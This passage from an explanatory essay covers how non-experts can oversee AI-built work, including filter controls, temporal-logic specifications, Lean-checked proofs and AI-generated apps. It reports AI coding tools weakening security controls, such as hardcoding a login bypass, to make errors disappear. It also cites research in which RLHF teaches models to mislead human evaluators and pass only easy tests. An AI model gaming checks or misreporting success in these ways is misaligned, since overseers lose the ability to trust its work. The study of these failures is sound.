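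- People with a vague but strong sense of what they disliked found labelling easiest. They rated it as less mentally demanding and less frustrating than the other systems. One participant with clear views, however, resented making 50 small decisions to convey a single preference.
- People who wanted to avoid a particular topic or event found rules easiest. One said that after a distressing event such as a bombing, a short list of relevant words would be enough.
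- People with clear but general preferences, such as removing hate speech, found prompts easiest.

Participants also considered how much they would have to read. They looked at an average of 133 comments with the labelling system and 127 with the rules, but only 53 with the prompts. This matters to someone building a filter to avoid reading unwanted comments. Some still chose rules because they could see exactly why the filter had removed a comment.

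The salon owner might well use all three. A rule can catch the rival salon's name, and a prompt can deal with insults to her staff. Labelled examples would suit the jokes that make her uncomfortable for reasons she can't quite explain.

### What expertise adds to the same tool

Nobody in the filter experiment was a programmer, so it can't show how experts would have used the same controls. In two other experiments, experts and non-experts used the same AI tool.

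*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 professional artists, who had worked in the visual arts for an average of 22 years, with 49 laypeople matched for education and for whether English was their first language. Participants all used the same image generator, which turned a prompt of up to 30 words into four pictures, and they picked the best of the four. In four trials, they tried to copy a reference picture as closely as possible. In the other four, they tried to make a picture as different as possible from the reference, even though the researchers had fixed the opening words of the prompt. For a reference photo of a grey Mini, for example, the prompt began with "A photo of a gray classic Mini Cooper".

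The researchers used CLIP to score how similar each picture was to the reference. CLIP is a model that turns pictures into lists of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists, and identical pictures score 1. In the copying task, the laypeople's pictures scored 0.03 lower than the artists', which typically scored about 0.9. In the other task, where a lower score was better, the laypeople's pictures scored 0.02 higher than the artists'. Both differences were statistically significant, but whether the person was an artist explained only about 3% of the variation in the copying task and 1% in the other. The copying gap looks less trivial when compared with the standard deviation of scores within each group, which was 0.032 for artists and 0.041 for laypeople.

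The artists' advantage came from their prompts. They seemed more likely to specify a style, which was associated with better results. They were no better than laypeople at choosing among the four pictures, although these were usually so alike that skill at judging them could make little difference. Experience with AI tools had no reliable effect.

A language model could also write the prompts. GPT-4o's copies were about as close as the artists' and 0.04 closer than the laypeople's. In the second task it did better on average than both groups, although people produced the best individual results and the artists' pictures were more varied. So for copying, having GPT-4o write the prompt would have helped the average layperson at least as much as an artist's training.

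### Planning an article and writing one

Expertise made a bigger practical difference at IG Group, a British financial technology firm. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) had 78 employees plan and then write an article for the company's website. The web analysts wrote such articles regularly. The marketing specialists didn't write them but knew the kind of work involved. The technology specialists, who included software developers and data scientists, had no background in marketing or writing. The researchers gave randomly chosen participants a generative AI tool, and graders scored the work from 1 to 5.

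| Group | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts (12 people) | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists (26) | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists (40) | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

The scores appear in Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026), and the group sizes in an article by Rand (2026), *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*. In planning, AI cut the technologists' gap behind the web analysts from 0.80 points to 0.07 and closed the marketers' gap. In writing, marketers with AI came within 0.04 points of analysts with AI, but technologists remained about half a point behind, or roughly 13%. AI didn't improve the technologists' articles. Harvard Business Review gives their average score as 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without it, while Rand gives 3.42 as the score with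 AI. Across the study, AI cut the average writing time from 87 minutes to 22.

These averages are rough. Only 12 web analysts took part, some with AI and some without, so each of the experts' average scores depends on a handful of people. Differences of 0.04 or 0.07 could easily be chance. A difference of half a point is less likely to be, though its exact size is uncertain with so few experts. One article says IG executives did the grading, but the other says the researchers did, using a scoring chart from the firm's head of research.

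The researchers' interviews suggest that planning was easier for outsiders because a plan follows a template, with an outline, some keywords and a few main points. A developer can also tell whether a suggested topic looks sensible. Writing the article takes many small decisions about tone, emphasis and what will appeal to a reader. Experienced writers make these decisions largely by feel, so an outsider has no checklist to follow.

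*Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (2026), by Candelon and Bojinov (Bojinov worked on the experiment), reports that the technologists edited the AI's drafts as if they were technical documentation. The technologists took out "marketing spin", cut articles below the length that works best for search engines, and deleted the lines urging readers to act. One data scientist admitted adding "random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing.

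Other technologists pasted in the AI's text, according to Harvard Business Review. The score of an unedited draft is the deference baseline for this task, but neither of the two articles that report the scores includes it. If an unedited draft would have scored 3.9, the technologists who edited would have done better to leave it alone, and a novice should edit less. If it would have scored 3.4, their edits made little difference overall and the improvement came from the marketers' and analysts' edits, so a novice should find someone who knows marketing.

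The picture and article experiments used different scales, so their gaps can't be compared directly. Differences between the tasks may explain why laypeople kept up better with pictures. They could see the picture they had to copy or avoid, and the generator did all the drawing. They couldn't retouch the result, so someone with poor visual judgment had little chance to spoil it. The technologists had to decide what a good article was like, and they could change every word. That much control lets an expert improve a draft more, but it also lets a novice do more damage.

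### Several levels of detail at once

A tool can also offer broad and fine controls together. Designers have tried this in visual effects, where it is especially hard to translate what people want into the software's settings. Effects software builds a fire or a fountain out of many small particles. The artist controls them with numbers such as emission rate, particle lifetime and "velocity theta", which sets how widely the particles spread. A director may ask for an angrier fire, which no single number controls.

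*Elemental Alchemist* (Monteiro, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that builds a control panel around the user's request. If the user types "make it playful", a language model creates sliders at three levels. The top level has broad concepts such as "vibrancy", the middle level has attributes such as "colour transition" and "burst pattern", and the bottom level has the technical parameters. Moving a slider at one level moves the related sliders at the others.

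The link between levels is a weighted average:

Value of the broader control = Σ (weight × value of each narrower control) / Σ weights

Suppose "vibrancy" is a weighted sum of colour saturation (weight 0.6) and opacity variation (weight 0.4). If saturation is 0.5 and opacity variation is 0.25, vibrancy is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. When the user raises vibrancy to 0.6, the tool multiplies both values by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which gives 0.75 and 0.375. If one of them reaches its maximum, the tool applies the rest of the change to the other. The language model chooses the weights, which parameters appear, and how far each slider can move.

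Ten people with no experience in visual effects tried the tool on a campfire, a fountain and a superhero's powers. They used the middle level of controls most, turning to the broad concepts to see the extremes and to the technical parameters for fine adjustments. Most began with a prompt and then refined the result with the sliders. One participant estimated that the prompt got you 80% of the way and the controls the other 20%. A few relied almost entirely on prompts, and others used prompts mainly to ask for the sliders they wanted.

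The novices rated their satisfaction with the results at 4.5 out of 5 on average, but the study had no comparison tool and no outside judge. It shows that beginners can use and enjoy layered controls, but not that they get better effects with them than from prompts alone.

The panel also had faults that a beginner might not notice. Some participants weren't sure what labels such as "balance glow" meant. The weighted average treats each parameter as independent, but raising emission rate and particle lifetime together increases an effect's density by much more than the sum of the two separate increases. Five professionals from the researchers' own institution liked not having to search through irrelevant settings, but they wanted to see how the parameters were linked and to change the sliders' ranges. They also asked for a way to lock settings, because it was easy to override an earlier choice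 by accident.

Amin, Dutoit and colleagues did compare such controls with ordinary ones in *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026). Their photo editor, Atelier, takes a request such as "make the leaves pop" and creates a slider called "leaf contrast". In the paper's example, moving the slider from 100 to 128 raises the contrast setting from 20 to 49 and the whites from 8 to 41, and lowers the blacks from −12 to −44. The user can open the slider and change each number separately. Twelve people with image-editing experience, six intermediate and six professional, edited one photo with these AI-composed controls and another in the same editor without them.

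Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the version with AI-composed controls, and none preferred the ordinary version. Yet they rated their sense of control lower with the AI-composed controls (p = 0.046), even though they changed settings by hand about 26 times a minute, compared with 11 in the ordinary version. They took about the same time overall with both. The interviews suggest that participants could change the AI's values but often didn't know why it had chosen them. The controls also couldn't always produce the result participants wanted. One participant turned the sliders all the way up and still couldn't make an effect strong enough, and another couldn't get a boat to turn green.

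It is less clear whether the AI-composed controls made the work easier. Scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the two versions. Asked to compare them directly, six participants said the AI version took less mental effort, three said it took more and three saw no difference. Intermediate editors rated the AI version as less mentally demanding, while professionals' ratings hardly changed between versions (p = 0.027). That would make sense if the AI mainly saved less experienced people from searching for the right setting. But each group had only six people, and this was the one clear difference among several exploratory comparisons, so it may well be due to chance. Even the intermediate editors were practised, so it is unknown how beginners would have done. Amin and colleagues recorded how people worked and felt, but did not assess how good their pictures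 were.

### Does finer control take more skill?

How much skill fine control takes depends on whether "skill" means operating the control or judging what it has done. With older tools such as regular expressions, finer control clearly took more operating skill. AI has weakened that link. People who couldn't program wrote prompts that caught more unwanted comments than their keyword rules did, and beginners adjusted particle parameters by moving a slider with an everyday name.

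Whoever makes a fine adjustment still has to judge whether it helped, and the technologists at IG often couldn't. In the filter experiment, Wang's participants had all the knowledge the task required, since it concerned only their own tastes, but they still struggled to make their filters more precise. The argument against fine control, that non-experts lack the knowledge to make fine distinctions, doesn't account for this difficulty.

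None of these experiments tests the premise directly. A direct test would give novices and experts both coarse and fine controls for the same task, and have independent judges score the results. The filter experiment included no experts, and the picture and article experiments gave everyone the same tool. The Atelier study varied both expertise and controls, but it had six people in each skill group, included no real novices and didn't score the pictures. The evidence fits the view that finer control requires better judgement, but doesn't show how much better or for which tasks.

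A reasonable but untested rule is to use the finest control whose effects you can judge yourself, and to leave finer controls at their defaults or to someone who can judge them. The comment filter's owner can use a slider if she agrees with the platform's idea of toxicity and only wants to change how strict the filter is. Otherwise, she can start with a prompt, add a rule for exact names, and label examples of what she can't describe. If rewording the prompt stops helping, she should try another kind of control. To tell when that happens, she needs some comments that she sorted before she began, as the participants in the experiment had.

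By the same rule, she should leave some settings alone. She can read a removed comment and decide whether it should have been removed. But if she shortens the time the site holds a slot during payment, customers whose banks are too slow will lose their slots and leave without her knowing, so she will have nothing to judge the change by.

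## Formal rules and machine-checked proofs

The salon owner can't tell by clicking around her site whether it could ever give two customers the same slot. A computer might be able to settle the question if someone first wrote the requirement as a formal specification, a statement in a logical language that gives every expression one exact meaning. Software can check a program, a robot's plan or a mathematical proof against such a specification. This is appealing for oversight because nobody has to follow the code or the reasoning, which a non-expert usually can't do.

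Somebody still has to decide whether the specification is the right one. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its stated requirements, from validation, which checks that those requirements capture what people need. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's view that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, which validation is meant to catch, rather than from mistakes in carrying them out.

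### "Always" and "eventually"

Rules for robots usually concern time, so engineers often write them in temporal logic. They often use two of its operators. "Always", written G for "globally", means that a condition holds at every step of a period. "Eventually", written F for "finally", means that it holds at at least one step. In signal temporal logic (STL), engineers write each operator's period in brackets.

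Suppose a robot has 30 steps to bring a parcel to a desk without bumping into a visitor who is standing in the room. Someone writes this rule, in which ∧ means "and":

G[0,20](distance to visitor > 1) ∧ F[0,30](at desk)

The rule requires the robot to stay more than one square from the visitor at every step from 0 to 20, and to be at the desk at some step from 0 to 30. A robot that drives straight to the desk will be fine, but the rule also permits the robot to wait in a corner until step 20, hit the visitor at step 24 and reach the desk at step 29. Extending the distance requirement to step 30 rules out that plan. The robot could still reach the desk and drive off again with the parcel, because the rule requires it to be there at only one step.

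A computer can instantly confirm that the bad plan obeys the rule. It will not flag the plan unless someone has also specified, in equally exact terms, that hitting visitors after step 20 is unacceptable.

### Capture the flag

Researchers have often said that people can read and understand formal rules. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic and found that none had tested it on people, so they tested it themselves on 62 adults. They recruited most of them from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and others from research groups in formal methods, the field that studies such rules.

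The participants judged rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue robot had to reach a flag and bring it home, and in some games it also had to avoid red opponents that never moved. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each participant saw 30 pairs of a starting position and a rule, drawn at random from 60. For each one there were three possible answers:

- The rule is valid, because every plan that obeys it wins.
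- The rule is invalid, because no plan can obey it.
- The rule is invalid, because some plan that obeys it loses.

Participants were right on 13.6 of the 30 on average, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored about 33%. Half of the 60 rules were valid, so someone who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%. The average participant scored below this deference baseline. The scoring was fairly strict, since a participant who saw that a rule was faulty also had to pick the right fault.

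Participants were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed the blue robot to lose, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone who did this with the parcel robot would picture it driving straight to the desk and approve the rule.

Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as English text with each condition on its own line, and some as decision trees, which lead the reader through a series of yes-or-no questions. They tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main difficulty.

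Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (a correlation of 0.28). But the 13 who knew the field well were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, so an owner who hired one of them to approve a rule couldn't rely on the expert's confidence as a sign that the rule is sound. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, though the difference was too small to be of practical use.

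The participants were all new to this task and lost only a small bonus for a wrong answer. People who work with a robot every day might do better. Siu and colleagues don't apply their figures to real robots. The rules were also much simpler than real ones. Siu told MIT News (2023) that they were equivalent to no more than a paragraph of text.

### Practice and feedback

Perhaps people would do better if they had to work through what a rule allows. Hurley's team, which included Siu, tested this with 55 adults and a similar game, in which blue had 30 steps to reach a goal. One group only judged whether ten rules were valid. Two other groups had to draw three winning routes that obeyed a rule before calling it valid, or one losing route that obeyed it before calling it invalid. For one of these two groups, the software also rejected any route that broke the rule.

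Average accuracy was 62% without drawing, 66% with drawing, and 67% with drawing and feedback. The differences were not statistically significant, although the groups that drew routes spent about twice as long on the task. The overall average of 65% is not directly comparable to the earlier 45%, because there were now only two possible answers and guessing would have scored 50%. Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy between 60% and 70% unacceptable for most practical uses.

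The drawings suggest why the exercise didn't help more. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the rule they were supposed to obey. But when a rule was invalid, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They had understood the rule well enough to find winning routes, but a faulty rule can allow many of these, so drawing three doesn't rule out a losing one.

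One participant described a better habit of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing whether people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers, are better at this than laypeople or logicians. They also suggest having software find the borderline cases and show them to the person.

### Misreading the operators

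Capture the flag required people to understand a rule and to imagine everything it allowed. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied understanding on its own, using linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of STL in which time is a series of steps. They began the project after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining the logic in a talk. Neither he nor the audience noticed, though some listeners knew the logic.

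Students in a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used the logic before did short exercises. Students who had practised with the logic in class got 23% to 24% of translations from formulas into English wrong, and 47% of translations from English into formulas. The researchers got 15% and 28% wrong. Even people with experience therefore made mistakes about twice as often when writing a rule as when reading one.

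The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". A formula with no time operator applies only to the present step, so "if the corridor is blocked, stop" would govern only the robot's first step. Several people also mistranslated the instruction that a red light should be on in exactly one step. They wrote a formula meaning "eventually, the light is on and from the next step it is always off". A light that flashes five times before going off for good also satisfies this formula, because "eventually" can refer to the last flash.

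English keywords can also cause errors. In temporal logic, "the alarm rings until someone resets it" guarantees that the reset happens, whereas in everyday speech it may describe an alarm that nobody ever resets. About half of one class of 57 students showed signs of missing this difference. Their software also had an operator called "after", which applies to a single statement about the next step. Some students wrote "this after that", as in English, and the software accepted the formula but gave it a meaning they didn't intend.

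People without training can do well on some tasks involving formal logic. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a study of a tool called ASQ-IT, participants who had never studied logic wrote and interpreted formal queries about a simulated driver's behaviour, and most of their answers were correct. But writing a query only requires describing the behaviour one wants to see, while approving a rule requires considering every behaviour it would allow, including ones the approver would never think of.

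### Seventeen million lines

Mathematics offers the strongest case for machine checking. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that no paper accompanied the proof. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check down to the basic rules of logic.

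Nobody could have read the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in a day, but by the next day the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, had certified it as correct. People took longer to understand it. Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, is a readable guide to the proof. By 22 November, the guide had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

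The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is the communities' own account of what they checked. They confirmed that the code compiled, and dozens of people reproduced this. They then ran the proof through several independent checking programs, written in different programming languages, because a checker can be faulty. Lean had already had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through. Two of the checkers come with a proof that they can't accept a false proof. The communities ran these checks on an exported copy of the proof so that any malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere.

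These steps require very little mathematical judgement. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the commands for repeating them, and one checker took less than four minutes on a powerful machine. A person who has never heard of the zeta function could run the checker and get a trustworthy answer.

The answer would be that the code proves a certain statement, which may not be the Riemann hypothesis. To address this, the communities took the statement from Mathlib, where experts in both Lean and number theory had already examined it. They put it in a separate file that used only Mathlib's definitions, and had two independent programs confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Otherwise, an easier claim might have been given a familiar name somewhere in the 17 million lines of code.

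Mathlib's version takes two lines of code and states that wherever the zeta function is zero, the input has a real part of 1/2, unless the input is −2, −4, −6 and so on, or is 1. A reader still has to know why those exceptions belong there and trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described the formal statement and the theory behind it more than a year before the proof appeared, so the people who wrote the statement were not adjusting it to suit this proof.

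### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Other theorems are harder to state precisely. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which set out the four tests that the Lean communities applied, begins with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. In the correct version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. The faulty version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. It is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

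People would notice that error, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because its proof passes every mechanical check. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to the Xena Project, the code for about 38 of the 290 didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code proved more than this, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" and looked no further could easily have assumed that it did.

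Sometimes even an expert can't confirm the statement quickly. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of it, but the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because it was short and used definitions that people had already vetted.

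AI has also made formal proofs much faster to produce. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic generated a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. As proofs become easier to produce and checking them becomes routine, more of the remaining human work lies in deciding what to prove.

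### From wishes to formal rules

Recent research tries to spare people from writing that statement themselves by having language models translate their requirements into temporal logic. The person still has to judge the translation. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) treats this as a central difficulty and has the model explain which part of the formula expresses which part of the request. It also discusses drawing formulas as timelines. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) describes a feedback loop meant to let non-experts correct a rule without reading its formal notation. Explanations might expose an obvious mistranslation, but they are less likely to expose an unintended loophole, given that Siu's participants did no better with rules in English.

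A more promising approach is to ask users about particular events instead of rules. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a user teaches a program a rule for deliveries by accepting or rejecting example runs. She accepts a run in which a delivery follows a pickup and rejects one in which both happen at once. The program generates a candidate rule that a delivery must follow every pickup. Before accepting this rule, it searches for another that also fits her answers, and then for a run that only one of them allows. It finds a run with two pickups in a row followed by one delivery, which the first rule allows. She rejects that run, so the first rule is wrong.

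The software has found the awkward case for her, as Hurley's team recommended. Such cases help even specialists. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that its authors, who were trained in logic, refined their own rules for dangerous traffic situations with a tool that shows examples of what a formula allows. But the method of learning from example runs assumes that the user knows what behaviour she wants and lacks only the notation. If she has never considered whether a robot should carry two parcels at once, her answer may be little more than a guess.

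It is also unclear how much these aids help complete beginners. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), participants with an AI tool completed 85.7% of their tasks, but the group was only seven master's students with six weeks' experience of the language. In *SpecSyn* (2026), the 17 graduate students who rated machine-written specifications all had training in the notation.

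For the booking site, a developer might propose the rule that a stylist never has two appointments at the same time. A computer could check whether the software follows this rule, even when two customers press "book" at once. The salon's owner is better placed than the developer to see that the rule is wrong for her salon, where a stylist often cuts one customer's hair while another's colour develops. She is less likely to notice that the rule doesn't stop the site from charging both customers' deposits twice.

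## Checking finished work by reading and running it

The salon owner's booking site now loads, takes deposits and sends reminders. Since she can't read its code, her two main ways to judge it are to read the AI's explanation of what it built and to make a few bookings and see what happens. Programmers do both too, but Sarkar and Drosos found that programmers also skim the code between trials.

Reading an explanation can reveal a bad approach if the explanation mentions the relevant step and matches the code, and running the site can reveal faults that appear on screen while she tests it.

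| Fault in the booking site | Would reading the explanation reveal it? | Would trying the site reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The "book" button does nothing | Probably not | Yes, at once |
| Regulars have to pay a deposit | Yes, if the explanation covers deposits | Yes, if she books as a regular |
| There is no way to enter staff holidays | Only if she notices the omission | Only if she looks for the setting |
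| Strangers can open the customer list by typing its web address | Only if the AI mentions it | Only if she tries that address while logged out |
| Two people who press "book" together get the same slot | Only if the AI mentions it | Hardly ever, with one person testing |

The last three faults, a missing step, a security hole and a rare case, will usually pass both checks.

### Ten marketers and eight analyses

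Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied checking by reading alone. They recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least once a month. All had degrees, but none had professional experience in programming or data science. Each participant assessed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictional TV company. Llama 3.1, a language model, wrote and ran the code for the analyses, then explained its methods and results in plain English. Participants saw only the explanation and listed anything wrong or missing.

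Virk and Liu took several steps to encourage participants to be critical. They corrected the explanations by hand to make sure they described the code faithfully and plainly. Every task included a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before judging it, and the top three earned a $6 bonus in addition to their $8 fee.

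Even so, no flaw was found by all ten participants, many were found by only one, and some that could have led to bad business decisions were found by nobody. A lack of technical knowledge explains only part of this. About 72% of the flaws that participants did report involved technical content, so they could criticise a statistical method to some extent. But they also missed things they knew from their own work, and they were better at noticing a wrong step than a missing one. For example, most didn't object when the AI ignored seasons and holidays in explaining why sales peaked on certain dates.

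All ten also missed a flaw in the AI's work on the third task, which was to maximise sales by adjusting things such as advertising. The AI considered only levels that the company had already tried, so it could never recommend a bigger advertising budget than before. Virk and Liu point out that noticing this takes critical thinking rather than technical knowledge. This example is debatable, though, because the task asked for "reasonable ranges". A data scientist might defend the AI's caution, since 27 weeks of data are a poor guide to budgets the company has never tried. The missed holidays are better evidence that people don't always apply what they know.

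### One price out of a range

The fourth task asked how far sales would rise above average if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. To answer it, the AI should have predicted sales at prices throughout the range, picked the highest prediction and compared it with the average:

Increase = (highest predicted sales at any price from $800 to $1,200 − average sales) / average sales

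Instead, the AI tested only a price of $1,000. Suppose sales average $100,000 a week, and the model would predict $104,000 at a price of $800, $112,000 at $900, $107,000 at $1,000, $101,000 at $1,100 and $95,000 at $1,200. The best of these prices is $900, which raises sales by 12%. The AI's method finds only a 7% rise, and a manager who relies on it sets the price $100 too high.

Running the code doesn't expose this error, because the program finishes normally and prints a plausible number. A reader can catch it just by comparing the question, which was about a range, with the explanation, which mentions one price. Even so, only five of the ten participants noticed.

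Virk and Liu suspected that people overlooked the AI's decisions buried in paragraphs of text, or accepted them because they couldn't think of alternatives. In a follow-up with 18 people and newly generated answers, they set out every explanation in clearly separated steps. For half of each person's tasks, they also listed two alternatives for each step. On the pricing task, eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed that the AI had tested a single price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives.

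The alternatives had mixed effects on the other tasks. Many of the alternatives were technical, such as a different measure of prediction error, and on three of the eight tasks, including the pricing one, people found more flaws without them. On four others, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, though not the ones the alternatives pointed to. Perhaps seeing that one step could have been different made them question the rest. Only nine people saw each version, and the AI answers differed from those in the first survey, so even the improvement from five in ten to eight in nine could be chance.

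These people might do better with their own company's data, and current models make fewer mistakes than Llama 3.1. But the study also made checking easier than it is in real life, where nobody corrects the explanation that the salon owner reads. If the AI tells her that the site encrypts phone numbers, that claim is also AI output and may be wrong.

Several participants wanted something more concrete than a description of methods. A chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results". People can at least try out a running program.

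### Apps that only seem to work

In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had three AI coding systems build four web apps in stages, and checked each version against expectations they had written beforehand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app. They call these silent behavioural failures, because the app runs and looks plausible but doesn't do what the user wanted. In their opening example, a shopper enters a discount code and sees the message "Discount applied!", but the total doesn't change.

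Whether a trial run reveals such a failure depends on what the person tries and where she looks. The shopper only has to glance at the total. But one scheduling app lost its whole list of speakers when someone reloaded the page, so a user who never reloaded the page would have thought the app was fine.

Faults in features that used to work are especially easy to miss. The scheduling app was supposed to give each speaker only one slot. When the researchers later asked it to let several speakers share a slot, all three systems made the change but dropped the earlier rule. Similarly, if the salon owner asks for group bookings, the site might stop checking whether a stylist is already busy. She would naturally test a group booking, see that it works and test nothing else.

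FlowCheck lets users state such expectations by clicking on parts of the page. A user can specify, for example, that pressing "Apply" must change the total, and the tool then checks the code against that rule. It caught all 30 faults the researchers had planted, with no false alarms, while the best language model they asked to look for bugs caught 26. But FlowCheck's rules can fully express only 11 of the 23 original failures. The user also has to think of each rule, and the tool can't detect two simultaneous bookings colliding because it examines the code without running it.

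### Security holes

A successful trial run is least informative about security. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 publicly available web apps written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable, two popular AI coding tools. They found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the apps and confirmed 1,186 in total, about two-thirds of which they rated high or critical. The study shows that an app can be online and in use despite serious vulnerabilities, but it had no matched group of human-written apps, so it doesn't show whether AI made the apps less secure.

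More than half of the vulnerabilities came from breaking a security rule that the user's request hadn't mentioned, such as checking on the server whether someone is allowed to see a record. An app often looks the same without these rules. In one app, the login code contained a note to add a password check later and just log people in for now. A user who tested it with her own email address and password would get in, as expected. To find the hole, she would have to enter a wrong password and see that it worked too. This takes no technical knowledge, but she has to think of trying something that should fail.

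Running an app makes some programming mistakes easy to catch. For instance, calling a function that doesn't exist normally stops the program with an error. But one audited app called a nonexistent encryption function, and the surrounding code handled the error, so the app kept running and stored secrets without effective encryption.

Running an app and reporting its errors to the AI can even create security holes. In 100 cases, the AI removed a visible error by weakening a security control. When one app had trouble logging people in, the AI bypassed the normal login with a fixed username and password written into the code. This would have looked like a successful repair to the person who reported the error.

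In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 186 programming tasks and tested the solutions separately for function and security. The agent with the most working solutions passed the functional tests on 57% of tasks, but passed both kinds of test on only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure. The insecure share is probably lower for ordinary features, because the researchers chose features in which human programmers had once made a security mistake. The results are also for models from 2025.

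Newer models still make such mistakes. Deng's team recreated 70 of the situations in which the apps they had audited went wrong, and gave the same tasks to models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Given a short request like one a non-expert might write, the mid-range model produced the same or a similar hole in 25.7% of runs, and the strongest model did no better. Asking for production-ready code cut the rate to 11.0%, while asking the AI to review its changes cut it only to 23.8%. Detailed technical instructions raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the AI followed them more literally. A non-expert may therefore do better to ask for production-ready code than to copy technical instructions she doesn't understand.

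Reading can help with some of these holes. In about a fifth of the runs that produced one, the AI recognised the risk but went ahead anyway, often leaving a warning or comment instead of fixing it. An owner who reads such a warning can ask for a fix, even if she doesn't understand the details.

### Knowing about the risk

Fawzy and colleagues surveyed vibe coders and found that non-developers, novices and professionals were about equally aware that AI-generated code can be faulty. All three groups also tended to agree that they usually run the code once to see if it works. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), the same researchers' earlier review of what practitioners write online, describes this habit as "equating success with correctness".

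The groups differed more in how they responded to faults. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI to try again instead of looking for the cause themselves. They also gave up on faults more often and checked code less often. Fawzy and colleagues call this difference between awareness and response a possible "perception–action gap".

Professionals may feel that they ought to say they check code. The answers are also not entirely consistent, since the groups differed in how often they said they checked code but not significantly in whether they ran it without checking it first. The questions about awareness were general, and someone can agree that AI-generated code hides problems without suspecting that a login page might accept any password. Asking the AI to try again can be sensible for someone who can't debug, but she still has to judge whether the new version is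 right.

### When training rewards approval

The limits of human checking can also affect what AI systems learn, because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can reward wrong answers when annotators miss the errors.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each output. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The students tended to write a few simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

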